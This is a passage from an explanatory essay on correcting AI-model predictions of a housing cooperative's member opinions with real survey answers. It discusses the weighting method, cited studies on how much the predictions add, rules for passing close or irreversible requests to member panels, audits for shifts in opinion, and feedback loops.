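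A later refinement gives the predictions a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The estimate is then 58 + λ × 2 percent. For the model that was wrong about 60 people, the best weight is about 0.4, which gives 58.8% plus or minus 6.4 points. So even this model helps slightly if the federation gives its predictions less weight.

The method assumes that the people asked are a random sample of the population in question and that the model has not learned from their answers, but it assumes nothing about how the model works or how good it is. The interval above also requires a reasonably large sample. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirms that the method keeps its stated error rates, whereas treating predictions as real answers does not. But Wei and Zhu (2026) note in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that the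 method does not by itself correct for people who don't respond. If members who favour sublets tend to ignore surveys, the correction will be wrong too.

### How much the predictions add

Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions about opinions and health from two large American surveys, using census records of more than three million people. Ordinary statistical models trained on survey answers made the average estimates as precise as those from a survey about 7% to 12% larger. The best language models gave a gain of under 3%. The models had only facts such as age, education and occupation, so a cooperative that has its members' earlier answers might gain more.

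Language models had an advantage on questions with no earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) finds that this advantage varies widely. A language model's knowledge was worth about 600 real observations for predicting who owns a home, but only about 20 for predicting hourly wages.

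Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested four ways to have language models answer three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the estimated averages missed the real ones by 35% to 86%. With 100 real answers and a well-chosen λ, they missed by 3% to 5%. Most of this improvement must have come from the 100 people, because the best λ averaged only between 0.05 and 0.3 and the predictions added at most 14% to the effective sample size. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 answers alone.

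They also tested ways to divide 1,000 real answers between training the model and correcting it, and errors were smallest when 200 went to training and 800 to correction. A cooperative that collects its members' votes might be tempted to use too many of them for training.

The correction applies to the average, so it can make the prediction for a particular group worse. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The correction also doesn't fix the predictions for individuals. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that checking one question at a time can hide this problem. In its main tests, every language model matched the range of real respondents less well than a simple method that drew each answer independently. A board looking for a compromise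 on noise, deposits and subtenants together would need to predict each member's combination of views, and those predictions can be wrong even when the percentages for each question are correct.

The method helps a single cooperative much less than it helps the federation. If 25 of the 100 members answer, their answers alone give a margin of error of about 17 points. Adding a model that predicts 80% of members correctly reduces it to about 15, but so would asking five more members. The method also needs real answers to each new question, so it suits a standing rule on sublets better than the fifty requests that arrive each day.

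If the board can only ask members about some questions, it should not simply choose the ones on which the model is least accurate. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that a model's accuracy doesn't necessarily show how much another human answer would help. Suppose members rate their tolerance of noise from 1 to 7. If the model's prediction for every member is exactly one step too tolerant, a few real answers are enough to correct it. If its errors are scattered in both directions, the board needs many more answers, even if the errors average out to zero.

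### Requests the system should hand over

The system needs rules for deciding which requests to pass to the members. One rule is to pass on any request with a narrow predicted margin, using past votes to set the cutoff. Suppose the cooperative has 20 old votes that the model did not learn from, and the model's predictions of support for them were off by at most 14 percentage points. The system could then pass on every request with predicted support between 36% and 64%. Outside that range, a predicted verdict can be wrong only if the error is larger than 14 points. If the next request is similar to the old ones, the chance that its error will be larger than all 20 earlier errors is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

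A narrow margin also matters when the modeler combines several predictions of the same verdict. Suppose she runs 14 versions of the model, each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of the versions is right 93.8% of the time overall. But according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), when the versions are split, the chance that the majority is right is

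1 / (1 + (0.3/0.7)^d)

where d is the size of the lead. For a split of 8 to 6, d is 2 and the chance is only 84.5%. For 11 to 3 it is 99.9%. So the members should not take the system's overall accuracy as a guide to its close calls. If the versions share errors, as they probably do, even these figures are too high.

The model may also give a confidence level with each prediction, but the cooperative has to test these levels too. Real panels should approve about nine in ten of the requests that the model gives a 90% chance of approval. Even a model that passes this test can make a wrong prediction with high confidence when its records contain no requests of that kind. The members could therefore require the system to send a panel any request unlike those they have already decided, such as the first one involving medical equipment, however high the confidence level.

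For decisions that are hard to undo, the threshold should be lower. A simple rule is to ask the members whenever

(chance that the prediction is wrong) × (cost of a wrong decision) > (cost of asking)

If five members each spend 15 minutes on a request, asking the group takes 75 minutes of their time. If the model's prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, asking is worthwhile when a wrong decision would do more harm than losing 25 hours of the members' time. Felling the old tree in the courtyard is well above that threshold, while letting a neighbour try a treadmill for a week is well below it because he can stop tomorrow.

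A refusal can be as hard to undo as a permission. If the system refuses the oxygen machine and the members reverse the decision in summer, the man will already have gone three months without it. Waiting for a panel can also do harm, so the cooperative needs a rule that applies until the panel decides. It could let the man run the machine for a few nights while five members consider the request, because a few bad nights for the neighbour are a smaller harm than the man might suffer without it.

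When the system hands a request over to the members, it could lay out the options and ask them to choose, which *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* calls structured deferral. When both users in that study had the same single favourite, the models usually went back to recommending it, and the cooperative's system could do the same.

The requests that members decide this way are useful for improving the model on hard questions. Because they are not a random sample, the cooperative can learn little from them about the requests the system did not pass to members, so it still needs its audit.

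### When opinions change

A model that passed every check in spring can fail in summer if members' opinions change. Suppose one noisy subtenant turns many of the federation's members against sublets, and real support falls to 45%. The model, trained on old answers, still predicts 70%. If the federation subtracts the ten-point overestimate it measured in spring, it gets 60% and adopts a rule that most members now oppose.

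Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of change. One version allows the mix of people to change, for example if many young families join the federation, as long as people with the same traits still give the same answers. That condition fails here because the same people have changed their minds.

They used another version to count plankton in images from 2014, correcting a model's labels with images that people had labelled in 2013. The proportion of plankton had changed between the two years, but the method assumes that plankton looked the same in both. The federation would have to assume that supporters of sublets have the same mix of traits now as in spring, and that opponents do too. If mostly retired members turned against sublets, this method fails too, and the federation has no substitute for asking a new sample.

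The cooperative can watch for such changes by repeating its audit of 30 doubtful requests each quarter and suspending the system if panels disagree with five or more of its predictions. The audit would almost never lead to a suspension if only five of the 90 doubtful decisions were wrong, but it would about 80% of the time if 18 were wrong. Members might still use a bad model for a quarter, or perhaps two, before they found out. After an event that obviously affects opinion, such as a fire or a sharp rise in rent, suspending predictions on related requests at once would be safer.

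### When predictions shape the answers

The system's own decisions can also spoil the records it learns from. Suppose the members decide nine of the 90 doubtful requests each quarter and the system decides the other 81. If the modeler retrains it on all 90 verdicts, nine-tenths of the new data are its own predictions. If it underestimated support for medical requests by 20 points, and each retraining closed a tenth of the gap, its estimate would still be 13 points too low after a year. The minutes would also list many refusals that looked like the cooperative's settled policy.

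Marking each recorded verdict as real or predicted, and training only on the real ones, keeps the model from learning from its own predictions, but it doesn't stop people from adapting to the model. Residents may learn that requests mentioning a doctor usually succeed and start mentioning one. Those with unusual requests may stop asking because they expect a refusal, so the cases that would expose the model's mistakes never reach a panel.

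The members' opinions may change too. If the system permits sublets for a year and the subtenants are quiet, members who would have voted no may come to accept sublets. The audit would then show growing agreement between the panels and the model, because the members have moved towards a model that was wrong at first. This need not be bad, since people also learn from living with decisions they voted for. But a year of refusals could equally move members towards the model, since they might come to see sublets as something the cooperative doesn't do.

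A single cooperative can hardly tell this effect from an ordinary change of opinion, because it doesn't know what its members would have thought without the system. The federation could find out by randomly choosing ten of its hundred cooperatives to go without predictions for a year, and surveying members of all hundred about sublets at the start and end. If opinions shifted much more in the other ninety, the system would be the likely cause.
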